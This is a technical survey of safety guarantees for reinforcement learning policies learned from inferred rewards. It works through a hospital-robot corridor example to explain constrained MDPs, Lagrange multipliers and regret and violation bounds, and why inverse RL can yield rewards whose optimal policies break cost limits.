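# Safety guarantees for policies learned from inferred rewards

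## Inferred rewards, constraints and the forms a safety guarantee takes

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to collect as much reward as possible. Somebody has to specify the reward, but nobody knows how to write down a good one for a task like driving or nursing. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead estimates a reward function that makes sense of a person's behaviour. The machine then learns a policy (a rule for acting) that maximises the estimated reward. A safety guarantee is a proof that the policy stays within some limit even though the estimate may be wrong.

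Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a hospital robot that learns from human demonstrations to lift patients out of bed. They argue that nobody should deploy it without a bound on how much worse its policy is than the best policy under the demonstrator's own reward. If the bound is too loose, the robot can ask for more demonstrations. However, the loss in reward and the frequency with which the robot drops patients are different quantities, and a guarantee about one may not apply to the other.

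### Policies and occupancy measures

The usual model is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has states $s$, actions $a$, a distribution over starting states, and transition probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. A reward function $R(s,a)$ gives the reward for each step. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each state. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 shrinks later rewards. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as an immediate one. The return $J_R(\pi)$ is the expected discounted sum of rewards.

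Most of the proofs in this field go through the occupancy measure, which records how often a policy visits each state and action, with later visits discounted:

$$\mu_\pi(s,a)=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\Pr(s_t=s,\ a_t=a).$$

To get the return, write the expected reward at time $t$ as a sum over states and actions, then swap the two sums:

$$J_R(\pi)=\sum_{t}\gamma^t\sum_{s,a}\Pr(s_t=s,a_t=a)\,R(s,a)=\sum_{s,a}\mu_\pi(s,a)\,R(s,a).$$

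So the return is linear in $\mu_\pi$. The same derivation with a cost function $c(s,a)$ in place of $R$ shows that the expected cost $J_c(\pi)$ is linear in $\mu_\pi$ too.

The return is not linear in the policy itself. Suppose a robot reaches a store room only if it turns left at two junctions in a row, and that one policy always turns left while another never does. If the robot tosses a fair coin once to choose a policy and follows it throughout, it arrives half the time. If it instead averages the two policies' action probabilities at each junction, it arrives a quarter of the time. "Mixture of policies" normally means the first method, which is the only one of the two that averages the occupancy measures.

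The possible occupancy measures form a convex polytope. Its defining equations require the discounted visits to each state to equal the state's starting probability plus $\gamma$ times the flow into it. As *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) sets out, any point $\mu$ in the polytope yields a policy that takes action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $\mu(s,a)/\sum_{a'}\mu(s,a')$. In states with no visits, the policy can choose any action. Planning therefore becomes a linear program.

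When there are many states, it is easier to describe each step by a few features $\phi(s,a)$, such as speed or distance to the nearest person, and to assume $R = w^\top\phi$ for some weights $w$. The feature expectations $f(\pi)$ are the expected discounted sums of these features under the policy $\pi$, so the return of $\pi$ is $w^\top f(\pi)$. Two policies with the same feature expectations have the same return under every reward of this form, including the unknown true one. One can therefore sometimes prove things about a policy without knowing $R$.

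### Why behaviour does not settle the reward

IRL needs an assumption about how the demonstrator's behaviour depends on the reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list the three standard ones. The demonstrator may be exactly optimal. It may be "Boltzmann-rational", taking each action with probability proportional to $\exp(\beta Q^*(s,a))$, where $Q^*$ is the best return available after that action and a larger $\beta$ means fewer mistakes. Or it may maximise return plus a bonus for randomness, an assumption called maximum causal entropy.

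Even when the assumption is right, many rewards fit the observed behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell called this "degeneracy" in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), which formally introduced the problem of inferring rewards from behaviour. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) notes that the degeneracy persists even with perfect information about optimal behaviour, so more data of the same kind does not remove it.

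Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish three reasons why behaviour does not identify a unique reward. First, a constant reward makes every policy optimal, so it explains any behaviour. Second, rescaling a reward or adding a constant to it doesn't change what the demonstrator would do. For example, state rewards of (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) represent the same preferences. These two are mostly problems of representation. The third is more serious: two rewards can agree on what is optimal in the observed environment but lead to different behaviour in another.

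For an exactly optimal demonstrator and a reward that depends only on the state, Ng and Russell's condition pins down everything that fits:

$$(P_\pi-P_a)(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R\ \ge\ 0\quad\text{for every action } a.$$

The matrices $P_\pi$ and $P_a$ contain the transition probabilities under the observed policy and under action $a$. The vector $(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R$ gives the long-run value of each state, so the condition requires only that no single deviation leads, on average, to better states. The inequalities are linear in $R$, and their solutions form a convex set that always contains $R=0$.

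Rewards that depend on transitions allow another freedom, potential shaping, which adds $\eta(s)-\gamma\eta(s')$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$, where $\eta$ is any function of the state. The discounted sum of these additions along a trajectory telescopes to $\eta(s_0)$, which no action can affect.

Skalse and Abate prove that, for the standard models of the demonstrator, the ambiguity in the learned reward causes no problems if the machine uses that reward in the environment where it learned it, but that this cannot be guaranteed in a new environment. Their analysis does not cover environments with constraints, which safety guarantees usually concern.

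Two common approaches preserve the ambiguity instead of choosing a single inferred reward $\hat R$. A consistent reward set keeps every reward under which the demonstrator is optimal to within a stated tolerance. A reward posterior also keeps all of these rewards, but weights each by its prior probability times the probability of the observed behaviour under that reward.

### Limits on cost, and their price

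A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a cost function $c$ and a limit $\xi$, and asks for

$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi)\le\xi.$$

A policy's violation is the amount by which its true expected cost exceeds $\xi$, or zero if it does not. Sometimes the cost function must also be learned from data, which is the task of inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL).

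A small example is enough to test most guarantees. On each trip, a hospital robot chooses between two routes. The short corridor earns reward 1 but has cost 1, because it goes through a ward and disturbs patients. The long way round has reward 0 and cost 0. The expected cost per trip may not exceed 0.3. If $p$ is the probability of taking the short corridor, then expected return and expected cost both equal $p$, so the best safe policy has $p=0.3$.

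That optimum is random, and it has to be. An MDP without constraints always has a deterministic optimal policy; a CMDP may not.

The standard way to analyse the limit is to charge for cost instead of forbidding it. For a price $\lambda\ge 0$ the Lagrangian is

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=J_R(\pi)+\lambda\,(\xi-J_c(\pi)).$$

For each $\lambda$, the maximum of $L$ over all policies is at least the best safe return, because the extra term is never negative for a safe policy. The multiplier $\lambda^*$ minimises this upper bound. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, prove that the smallest bound equals the best safe return if rewards are bounded and some policy has a cost strictly below the limit.

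Their proof uses the linearity above. Averaging the occupancy measures of the optimal policies for two different limits gives an occupancy measure that satisfies the average limit and earns the average return, so the best achievable return is a concave function of the limit. This function therefore has a supporting line at $\xi$. The line's slope, $\lambda^*$, is roughly how much the best return would increase if the limit allowed one more unit of cost.

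In the corridor example, $L = (1-\lambda)p+0.3\lambda$. This is largest at $p=1$ when $\lambda$ is at most 1, giving $1-0.7\lambda$, and at $p=0$ when $\lambda$ is above 1, giving $0.3\lambda$. The two lines meet at $\lambda^*=1$, where the value is 0.3, the same as the constrained optimum.

A strictly safe policy also caps the price. Substitute such a policy $\bar\pi$, with gap $g$, into the Lagrangian at $\lambda^*$. The result cannot exceed the best safe return $J^*$, so

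$$\lambda^*\le\frac{J^*-J_R(\bar\pi)}{g}.$$

Recent work, including *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026), still relies on a bound of this kind. The long way round has a gap of 0.3 and a return of 0, so the bound here is $0.3/0.3=1$, which equals the true shadow price.

Dropping the limit and subtracting $\lambda^*c$ from the reward can produce a policy that breaks the limit. In the corridor, the subtraction leaves both routes with reward 0, so every policy is optimal, including $p=1$, which breaks the limit by 0.7. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work through the same example with a limit of 3/4. They show that the constrained and unconstrained problems are equivalent if the objective includes a strictly convex penalty, such as one that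 favours randomness, because the optimum is then unique. Without such a penalty, $\lambda^*$ gives the right value but does not determine the policy. Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, use the gap between random and deterministic optima to prove that IRL alone can be unsafe.

A limit that binds also makes the reward harder to infer. Suppose the robot watches a porter who knows the limit and takes the short corridor on 30 per cent of trips. Corridor rewards of 0.01 and 100 both explain this, with $\lambda^*$ equal to the reward in each case. The behaviour shows that the limit binds but hardly anything about the size of $\lambda^*$. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove more generally that adding any nonnegative multiple of an active constraint's cost function to a reward that fits the behaviour gives another reward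 that fits. In one of their examples, the demonstrator likes some randomness and the true reward difference between two actions is 2. Without a limit, this demonstrator would take the better action 88 per cent of the time, but a limit holds it to 75 per cent. IRL that ignores the limit infers a difference of about 1.1.

### Three quantities to bound

Papers in this area use "safety guarantee" for bounds on at least three things.

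One is regret, the return a policy loses against the best policy under the true reward. Where there is a limit, it matters whether "best" means best of all or best among safe policies. Brown and Niekum, who have no separate constraint, use the former; Lindner and colleagues use the latter. Another is expected cost, hence the violation. The corridor shows how far apart the two can be:

| Probability of short corridor | Regret against best policy of all | Regret against best safe policy | Violation |
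| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.35 | 0.65 | −0.05 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.7 | 0.7 |

The policy with no regret by the first measure has the worst violation in the table, and the policy that never disturbs anyone has the most regret by either. Nor does it help to make the regret bound tight. If the short corridor were worth 0.01 instead of 1, every policy would have regret of at most 0.01, and $p=1$ would still break the limit by 0.7. (A regret figure also means nothing until someone fixes the scale of the reward, since doubling $R$ doubles the regret. Brown and Niekum do it by making the absolute weights sum to 1.)

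A small regret sometimes implies safety when the true reward already counts the harm. If the true reward subtracts 2 per unit of cost, the short corridor is worth $1-2=-1$, the regret of a policy is $p$, and a regret below 0.3 implies safety. If it subtracts exactly 1, every policy has zero regret. If it subtracts 0.5, the optimal policy always goes through the ward. So in this example a small regret implies a small violation only when the true reward subtracts more than $\lambda^*$ per unit of cost, and $\lambda^*$ depends on the task reward that the machine is trying to infer.

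The remaining quantity is the probability of a harmful event. A limit on expected cost does not rule out disasters. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) calls it a soft constraint because a policy may reach states whose cost is far above the limit if it does so rarely enough. For example, a cost of 1 on 30 per cent of trips and a cost of 30 on 1 per cent of trips both average 0.3. When costs cannot be negative, Markov's inequality gives a crude bound of $\xi/k$ on the chance of a cost of $k$ or more, but this bound applies to a single trip. A robot that obeys the limit with $p=0.3$ has a 97 per cent chance of going through the ward at least once in ten trips. Forbidding the event outright requires setting the limit at the lowest cost any trajectory can have, which is zero here, and the robot then always goes the long way round.

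### Worst case, high confidence, posterior probability

Any of these bounds can hold in different senses.

A worst-case statement covers every reward or cost function in some set, without assigning probabilities to them. Brown and Niekum's baseline is an example. If the absolute values of the reward weights sum to 1 and the demonstrator is optimal, a policy's regret is at most the largest gap between its feature expectations and the demonstrator's, whatever the true weights are. For costs, Lindner and colleagues prove that a mixture of safe demonstrated policies is safe under any linear cost functions for which the demonstrations were safe. Such bounds are often loose because the worst-case reward may be very unlikely given the demonstrations.

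A high-confidence statement allows for finite data. Suppose the robot wants to know how often the porter really takes the short corridor. By Hoeffding's inequality, after 600 independent trips there is at least a 95 per cent chance that the true frequency exceeds the observed one by less than 0.05. The 95 per cent belongs to the sampling: repeat the whole exercise many times, and at most one run in twenty goes wrong. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove a regret bound of this type. With $d$ features of size at most $B$, and rewards whose absolute weights sum to at most 1, it takes

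$$N=\left\lceil\frac{32B^2}{\varepsilon^2}\log\frac{2d}{\delta}\right\rceil$$

sufficiently long demonstrations to hold the regret to $\varepsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$. For ten features of size 1, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, that is 19,173 demonstrations. Their learner knows the costs and the limit and plans within them, so its policy is safe by construction and the theorem has only the regret left to bound.

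A posterior-probability statement assigns probabilities to the possible rewards, given the data. Suppose that after watching the porter the robot assigns probability 0.95 to a corridor reward of 1 and 0.05 to a reward of −1, and that it keeps $p=0.3$. Its regret against the best safe policy is 0 in the first case and 0.3 in the second. The worst-case bound on regret is 0.3, while the 95 per cent quantile (its value at risk) is 0. The 96 per cent quantile is 0.3. Uncertainty about the reward does not affect the expected cost, which is 0.3 in both cases because the robot knows the cost function.

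Brown and Niekum's main bound contains two distinct probabilities. The first determines which quantile of the regret over the reward posterior they bound. The second is a confidence level, 95 per cent in their experiments, which they add because they can only estimate that quantile from random samples of rewards. Drawing more samples tightens the estimate but does not correct a wrong prior or a wrong model of the demonstrator.

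## How an error in the reward becomes a constraint violation

A demonstrator's reward may already penalise harm, as in $R=r-\lambda c$, where $r$ is the task reward, $c$ is the cost, and $\lambda$ is the penalty per unit of cost. If a machine infers a slightly wrong reward $\hat R$ and maximises it without separately constraining the cost, its policy may exceed the cost limit $\xi$. The error in the reward bounds the policy's regret, and the regret bounds the violation. The second bound requires $\lambda$ to be greater than $\lambda^*$, the constraint's optimal Lagrange multiplier. This condition is restrictive, because when a demonstrator has to randomise to stay within a limit, IRL infers rewards with $\lambda=\lambda^*$.

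### From reward error to regret

Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest difference between $\hat R$ and $R$ at any state and action. The return is linear in the occupancy measure, so for every policy

$$|J_{\hat R}(\pi)-J_R(\pi)|\le\sum_{s,a}\mu_\pi(s,a)\,|\hat R(s,a)-R(s,a)|\le\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

The last step holds because the discounted visits add up to $1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots=1/(1-\gamma)$.

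Let $\pi^*$ be the best policy under $R$ and $\hat\pi$ the best under $\hat R$. The regret of $\hat\pi$ splits into three differences:

$$J_R(\pi^*)-J_R(\hat\pi)=\big[J_R(\pi^*)-J_{\hat R}(\pi^*)\big]+\big[J_{\hat R}(\pi^*)-J_{\hat R}(\hat\pi)\big]+\big[J_{\hat R}(\hat\pi)-J_R(\hat\pi)\big].$$

The middle one is at most zero, since $\hat\pi$ is the best policy under $\hat R$. Each of the others is at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, so the regret is at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. (If the planner only gets within $\kappa$ of the best return under $\hat R$, add $\kappa$.)

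The worst case occurs only when $\hat R$ undervalues the best policy and overvalues the chosen one. Errors in the same direction cancel. For example, adding 10 to every reward makes $\varepsilon$ equal to 10 but changes no decision. One can therefore subtract the constant that makes $\varepsilon$ smallest before measuring it, and some reward distances also discount other harmless differences.

If the task can change, though, the largest error at any single state is roughly the right measure. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) proves this. Suppose a learner's estimate of a shared reward is off by more than $\varepsilon$ at one state. An adversary sets a new task whose task-specific reward is the negative of that estimate. The learner adds the two and gets zero at every state, so every action seems equally good. The adversary then offers a choice between visiting the misjudged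 state and doing nothing. One option is worse by more than $\varepsilon$, and the learner may pick it.

How much data it takes to get $\varepsilon$ down is another matter. *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) splits the loss of a learned policy into a part due to $\varepsilon$ and a part due to planning with a different discount factor, $\hat\gamma$, from the true one. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the reward error is at most

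$$\frac{R_{\max}}{1-\hat\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\ln\frac{|S|\,|\Pi_{\hat\gamma}|}{\delta}},$$

where $N$ is the number of expert data, $|S|$ the number of states and $|\Pi_{\hat\gamma}|$ a count of policies. Take rewards of at most 1, $\hat\gamma=0.9$, and a grid with 36 states and four actions, hence at most $4^{36}$ policies. Getting the error down to 0.25 with 95 per cent confidence then takes about 45,000 data. A smaller $\hat\gamma$ reduces this number but makes the policy more short-sighted. Any bound of this kind also needs some rule that singles out the true reward among all those that fit.

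### From regret to violation

Let $J^*$ be the best task return that any safe policy achieves. Strong duality, which Paternain and colleagues proved for constrained reinforcement learning, means that no policy's Lagrangian at $\lambda^*$ exceeds $J^*$. In other words, for every policy,

$$J_r(\pi)\le J^*+\lambda^*\,(J_c(\pi)-\xi).$$

So breaking the limit by one unit can gain at most $\lambda^*$ in task reward.

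Now suppose that $\pi$ has regret $\rho$ under $R=r-\lambda c$. The best safe policy has a return of at least $J^*-\lambda\xi$ under $R$, and $\pi$ falls short of that by at most $\rho$:

$$J_r(\pi)-\lambda J_c(\pi)\ \ge\ J^*-\lambda\xi-\rho.$$

Substituting the upper bound on $J_r(\pi)$ and rearranging gives $(\lambda-\lambda^*)(J_c(\pi)-\xi)\le\rho$. If $\lambda>\lambda^*$, then

$$J_c(\pi)-\xi\ \le\ \frac{\rho}{\lambda-\lambda^*}\ \le\ \frac{2\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)(\lambda-\lambda^*)}.$$

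When $\lambda=\lambda^*$, the left side of the rearranged inequality is zero for any policy cost, so the inequality does not bound the cost. When $\lambda<\lambda^*$, the inequality reverses and implies that a policy with no regret has a cost of at least $\xi$.

In the corridor example, $\lambda^*=1$. Let the true penalty be 1.5, so the short corridor is worth $1-1.5=-0.5$ and the long way round is worth 0. The best policy under this reward always goes the long way. Suppose $\hat R$ is 0.25 too high for the short corridor and 0.25 too low for the long way. Both routes are then worth $-0.25$ under $\hat R$, so always taking the short corridor is an optimal policy, although its cost of 1 exceeds the limit of 0.3. If both errors are any larger in the same directions, always taking the short corridor is the only optimal policy.

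The regret here is 0.5, which equals $2\varepsilon$, so the first step of the chain is tight. The second step bounds the violation by $0.5/0.5=1$, but the true violation is 0.7. This bound is loose because regret compares the policy with always going the long way, which is more cautious than the limit requires. The best safe policy ($p=0.3$) is worth $-0.15$ under $R$. Always going the short way is worth 0.35 less than that, and $0.35/0.5$ gives the true violation of 0.7.

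For smaller errors the bound is much looser. At $\varepsilon=0.2$ it allows a violation of 0.8, but the robot still goes the long way every time and violates nothing. The violation jumps from 0 to 0.7 at $\varepsilon=0.25$ because a planner without constraints switches from one deterministic policy to another. So if a robot with a slightly wrong reward violates nothing in tests, that is only weak evidence that it would violate nothing with a slightly larger error.

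The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ often cancels in long tasks. If the robot makes repeated trips with $\gamma=0.99$, the regret bound grows a hundredfold, and so does the discounted cost allowed by a limit of 0.3 per trip. The factor matters when the limit applies to the whole task and covers an event that should hardly ever happen, such as dropping a patient.

### Choosing the penalty

A designer who can set $\lambda$ can make the bound as tight as desired, and needs only an upper bound on $\lambda^*$ to do so. Any policy known to be strictly safe provides one. *Sample-Efficient Constrained Reinforcement Learning with General Parameterization* (2024) uses $\lambda^*\le 1/((1-\gamma)g)$ for rewards between 0 and 1 and a policy that satisfies the limit with gap $g$. In the corridor this gives 3.3, which is looser than the bound of 1 obtained when the returns are also known. *Provably Efficient Safe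 Exploration via Primal-Dual Policy Optimization* (2020) sets the penalty to twice such a bound, so that $\lambda\ge2\lambda^*$ and the violation is at most $2\rho/\lambda$. In the corridor the penalty is then 6.7, and the always-short policy becomes optimal only if the reward error reaches 2.8 per route.

In IRL, the demonstrator's preferences determine $\lambda$; no one chooses it. If the demonstrator dislikes harm only slightly more than the limit requires, $\lambda-\lambda^*$ is tiny. To add a further penalty, a designer would have to know $c$, and could then impose the limit directly.

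*Provably Efficient Safe Exploration* uses a one-sided penalty, which applies to cost above the limit and gives no credit for cost below it. This removes the slack in the corridor calculation, but the penalty is nonlinear in the policy's total expected cost, so no reward function can express it. *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026) restates the result for this penalty, again with a coefficient above the optimal multiplier, and gives a version for a quadratic penalty without that condition. With the quadratic penalty, however, even a perfect planner with a perfect reward can break the limit. In the corridor, if the penalty is $5(p-0.3)^2$ above the limit, the best choice is $p=0.4$, which exceeds the limit by 0.1.

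When a policy must satisfy several limits, *A Primal-Dual Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Linear MDPs* (2024) bounds the worst violation by $\rho/(B-\sum_i\lambda_i^*)$, where $B$ caps the total penalty. With a plain reward of the form $r-\sum_i\lambda_ic_i$, the same derivation bounds only the sum of the terms $(\lambda_i-\lambda_i^*)(J_{c_i}(\pi)-\xi_i)$, which still allows a large violation of one limit if the policy stays far below another.

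This derivation relies on strong duality, which holds when the planner can choose among all policies. *Sample-Efficient Constrained Reinforcement Learning* notes that strong duality generally fails when the planner is restricted to a parameterised family, such as the policies that a neural network can represent. If the duality gap is $\Delta$, the derivation still holds with $\rho+\Delta$ in place of $\rho$. This adds $\Delta/(\lambda-\lambda^*)$ to the bound, and that term remains however accurate the inferred reward becomes.

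### What a demonstrator at the limit reveals

In the last example, $\lambda=1.5$ was enough to keep the demonstrator out of the ward without a limit. But only the limit holds the porter to the short corridor on 30 per cent of trips.

Lindner and colleagues prove (Proposition 1) that for some CMDPs, every reward function that IRL can return from an optimal demonstrator has optimal policies that violate the constraints, whatever the algorithm. Their proof uses one state and two actions. One cost function assigns 1 to the first action and 0 to the second, another does the reverse, and both have a limit of 1/2. A safe policy can choose neither action more than half the time, so the only safe policy chooses each with probability 1/2, and the demonstrator must follow it. If one action had a higher reward, always taking that action would be better than following this policy, so any reward function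 that makes the policy optimal must reward both actions equally. Always taking the first action is then also optimal, but it has a cost of 1, which exceeds the limit of 1/2.

Likewise, a reward that makes the porter's mixture of routes optimal must give both routes equal value, because otherwise he would do better to drop the worse one. The task reward minus the optimal penalty meets this condition, and IRL recovers it from his behaviour. This is the case $\lambda=\lambda^*$, in which every policy has zero regret and the bound does not limit the violation. The robot can therefore estimate this reward exactly, plan perfectly, and still go through the ward on every trip.

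The two-action example is extreme because no deterministic policy is safe, but the result doesn't depend on that. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) shows that a set of policies can be the optimal set for some reward exactly when it consists of all policies that take only permitted actions, with a fixed list of permitted actions for each state. No reward can therefore make "play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability" the only optimal policy.

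If a CMDP has no deterministic optimal policy, its demonstrator has to randomise, and any reward under which the demonstrator is optimal also makes some unsafe deterministic policy optimal. The demonstrator's occupancy measure is an average of the occupancy measures of deterministic policies that use only actions the demonstrator uses, and all of these policies are optimal under the inferred reward. The demonstrator earns the average of their task rewards, so at least one of them earns at least as much as the demonstrator. That policy must be unsafe, because otherwise it would be a deterministic optimal policy of the CMDP.

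The same tie can arise even when engineers know the cost function and the limit. In *ReLOAD*, Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2023) use the term "scalarization fallacy" for the expectation that folding the optimal multipliers into the reward gives an MDP with the same solution as the CMDP. They trained a simulated walker with an upper limit on its height. Learning looked stable when averaged over several runs, but within a single run the walker alternated between walking normally and lying on the ground. The standard training methods guarantee only that the average of the policies over training converges to a solution, so the final policy can be at either extreme. Their algorithm makes the final policy converge by adjusting each update, for both the policy and the multipliers, by the change in the gradient since the previous step. However, it needs the limit as an input, which IRL alone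 does not supply.

### One penalty for two demonstrators

Learning from several demonstrators might seem to help. If they have different goals but obey the same constraints, the learner could attribute whatever they all avoid to a shared penalty $\hat c$, then add that penalty to the reward for any new task.

Proposition 2 of Lindner and colleagues shows that such a penalty need not exist, even when the demonstrators' task rewards are known. They use the same two actions and limits, so both demonstrators have to toss the coin. The first demonstrator gets 1 for either action, and the second gets 0 for the first action and 1 for the other. Tossing the coin is optimal only if the task reward plus $\hat c$ is the same for both actions. The values of $\hat c$ for the two actions must therefore be equal for the first demonstrator but differ by exactly 1 for the second.

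In the corridor, suppose one porter values the short route at 1 and another at 2. Both take it on 30 per cent of trips. Their constraint prices are 1 and 2, and no single penalty equals both:

| Shared penalty on the short corridor | Porter with reward 1 | Porter with reward 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Indifferent | Always short, cost 1 |
| 1.5 | Always long, cost 0 | Always short, cost 1 |
| 2 | Always long, cost 0 | Indifferent |
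| 2.5 | Always long, cost 0 | Always long, cost 0 |

The last row shows a case that Proposition 2 does not rule out. No penalty explains both porters' behaviour, but a large enough one keeps both out of the ward, though they lose 0.3 and 0.6 in task reward. That penalty would fail with a third porter who values the short corridor at 3. Lindner and colleagues suggest that this happened in their driving simulation, where IRL broke the limits much more often after they transferred its learned penalty to a new reward. With their two opposing limits, a large penalty does not help at all, because the planner always takes whichever action the penalty does not discourage.

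### Three ways to avoid the tie

Both propositions assume a planner that maximises only reward. The usual remedy is to add the strictly convex penalty of Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, which makes the safe policy the only optimum of $r-\lambda^*c$. With an entropy bonus of weight $\beta$, the multiplier $\lambda^*$ in the corridor example rises to $1+\beta\ln(7/3)$. When $\beta=1$, the short corridor has value $-0.85$ after subtracting $\lambda^*c$, and the best policy takes it with probability 0.3.

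This also replaces the sudden jump by a gradual change. The table below shows the effect of the earlier error, 0.25 too high for the short corridor and 0.25 too low for the long way:

| Entropy bonus $\beta$ | True penalised value of short corridor | Probability of short corridor after the error | Violation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | −1.69 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| 1 | −0.85 | 0.41 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | −0.42 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
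| 0.1 | −0.08 | 0.98 | 0.68 |

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show more generally that if a policy's regret, entropy included, is at most $\rho$, then its action probabilities differ from the demonstrator's by at most $\sqrt{2\rho/\beta}$ in total, averaged over the states that the demonstrator visits. With $\rho=0.02$ and $\beta=1$ this is 0.2, so the probability of the short corridor changes by at most 0.1. Unlike the bound with $\lambda-\lambda^*$ in the denominator, this one holds at $\lambda=\lambda^*$. But it scales with the square root of the regret, so halving the permitted violation requires cutting the regret to a quarter.

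The remedy works only if the demonstrator behaves this way and the robot plans with the same entropy bonus. Suppose IRL assumes $\beta=1$ but the robot maximises the inferred reward without the bonus. From the porter, IRL infers $-0.85$ for the short corridor, so the robot always goes the long way, which is safe. If the limit were 0.75 and the porter went short on 75 per cent of trips, IRL would infer $+1.1$, and the robot would go short every time, exceeding the limit. The robot's safety therefore depends on whether the porter goes short on more than half of trips, a threshold that has nothing to do with safety. An entropy bonus gives every action some probability, so the policy can never meet a limit of zero in the corridor. The bonus also does not make a shared penalty work, because two porters who value the short corridor differently still need different penalties to arrive at the same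 30 per cent.

Another option, learning from demonstrators who do not randomise, solves only part of the problem. Some CMDPs have deterministic solutions, and Moskovitz and colleagues point to limits near the highest or lowest achievable value. With a corridor limit of zero, for example, the porter always goes the long way. A reward of $-1$ for the short corridor and 0 for the other explains this and has a safe policy as its only optimum, so not every reward IRL can return is unsafe. But a reward of zero for both routes fits the porter's behaviour equally well. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that a deterministic expert shows which action has the highest expected value but not by how much. In the corridor example, that difference is exactly $\lambda-\lambda^*$ when the task reward is 1, and an error of half that size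 on each route is enough to send the robot through the ward. An algorithm can pick a reward with a wide gap between the routes, as margin-maximising versions of IRL do, but the width then reflects how the algorithm scales rewards and is no evidence about the porter.

Finally, the robot could break ties in the demonstrator's favour. If both routes come out equal, it copies the porter's 30 per cent. This is safe if the reward is exact and the environment and limit stay the same, but the slightest error in the reward removes the tie. For example, an estimate of 0.001 for the short corridor instead of 0 makes always going short the unique optimum. The robot could instead treat all policies within some tolerance of the best as tied and choose the one closest to the demonstrator's. To allow for a reward error of $\varepsilon$, the tolerance has to be $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. But then the demonstrator's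 own policy is always among the candidates, so the robot simply imitates the porter and the inferred reward has no effect on the result.

*Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) gives a more general reason why tie-breaking cannot be built into the reward. Matching a demonstrator and obeying a limit on expected cost are both goals that depend on the whole distribution of states and actions through a convex function, and the paper shows that no fixed reward on states and actions can express such goals in general. The tie-breaking rule therefore has to be supplied alongside the reward. If the robot moves to a hospital where the short corridor passes two wards instead of one, taking it 30 per cent of the time, as the porter did, gives an expected cost of 0.6, twice the limit.

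## Bounding a policy's loss with samples of plausible rewards

The bounds in the last section start from the largest error in the inferred reward, which a robot cannot measure because it never sees the true reward. But it can calculate its policy's loss under any particular reward. Doing this for many rewards that fit the demonstrations gives a distribution of losses, and a high quantile of that distribution can serve as a bound. Brown and Niekum turned this idea into an algorithm.

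### The worst case over all rewards

Their baseline, the worst-case bound from the first section, uses only feature counts and ignores how plausible each reward is. Its proof takes one line. With $f(E)$ for the optimal demonstrator's feature expectations and $\sum_i|w_i|=1$, the regret of a policy $\pi$ is

$$w^\top\big(f(E)-f(\pi)\big)\ \le\ \sum_i|w_i|\,|f_i(E)-f_i(\pi)|\ \le\ \max_i|f_i(E)-f_i(\pi)|.$$

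A reward that puts all its weight on the feature with the largest gap can reach this bound, so tightening the bound requires ruling out some rewards.

A driving simulation shows how much that matters. A car travels faster than the traffic on a three-lane highway. The only demonstration lasts 100 steps, and its driver changes lanes at random but never hits a car or leaves the road. Brown and Niekum compared three policies. The first avoids collisions and prefers the right lane, the second stays on the road but ignores other cars, and the third stays on the road and tries to hit them. The feature-count bounds on their regret are 5.51, 1.93 and 4.11, so the safe policy has the highest bound. The car is in some lane at every step but collides only occasionally, so lane use accounts for most of the difference in feature counts. The worst-case reward for the safe policy depends only on lanes. A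 driver with that reward would probably not have changed lanes at random while avoiding collisions, but the bound doesn't reflect this evidence because it depends only on feature totals.

The bound can also be too low, because it assumes that the demonstrator is optimal and that the robot knows $f(E)$ exactly. A robot that copies a porter's mistake has a feature gap of zero, so its bound is also zero.

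### From demonstrations to a quantile

Brown and Niekum's own bound weights rewards by how well they explain each choice. They assume a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, so the probability of the demonstrations $D$ under a reward $R$ is

$$P(D\mid R)=\prod_{t}\Big[\sum_b\exp\big(\beta\,(Q^*_R(s_t,b)-Q^*_R(s_t,a_t))\big)\Big]^{-1},$$

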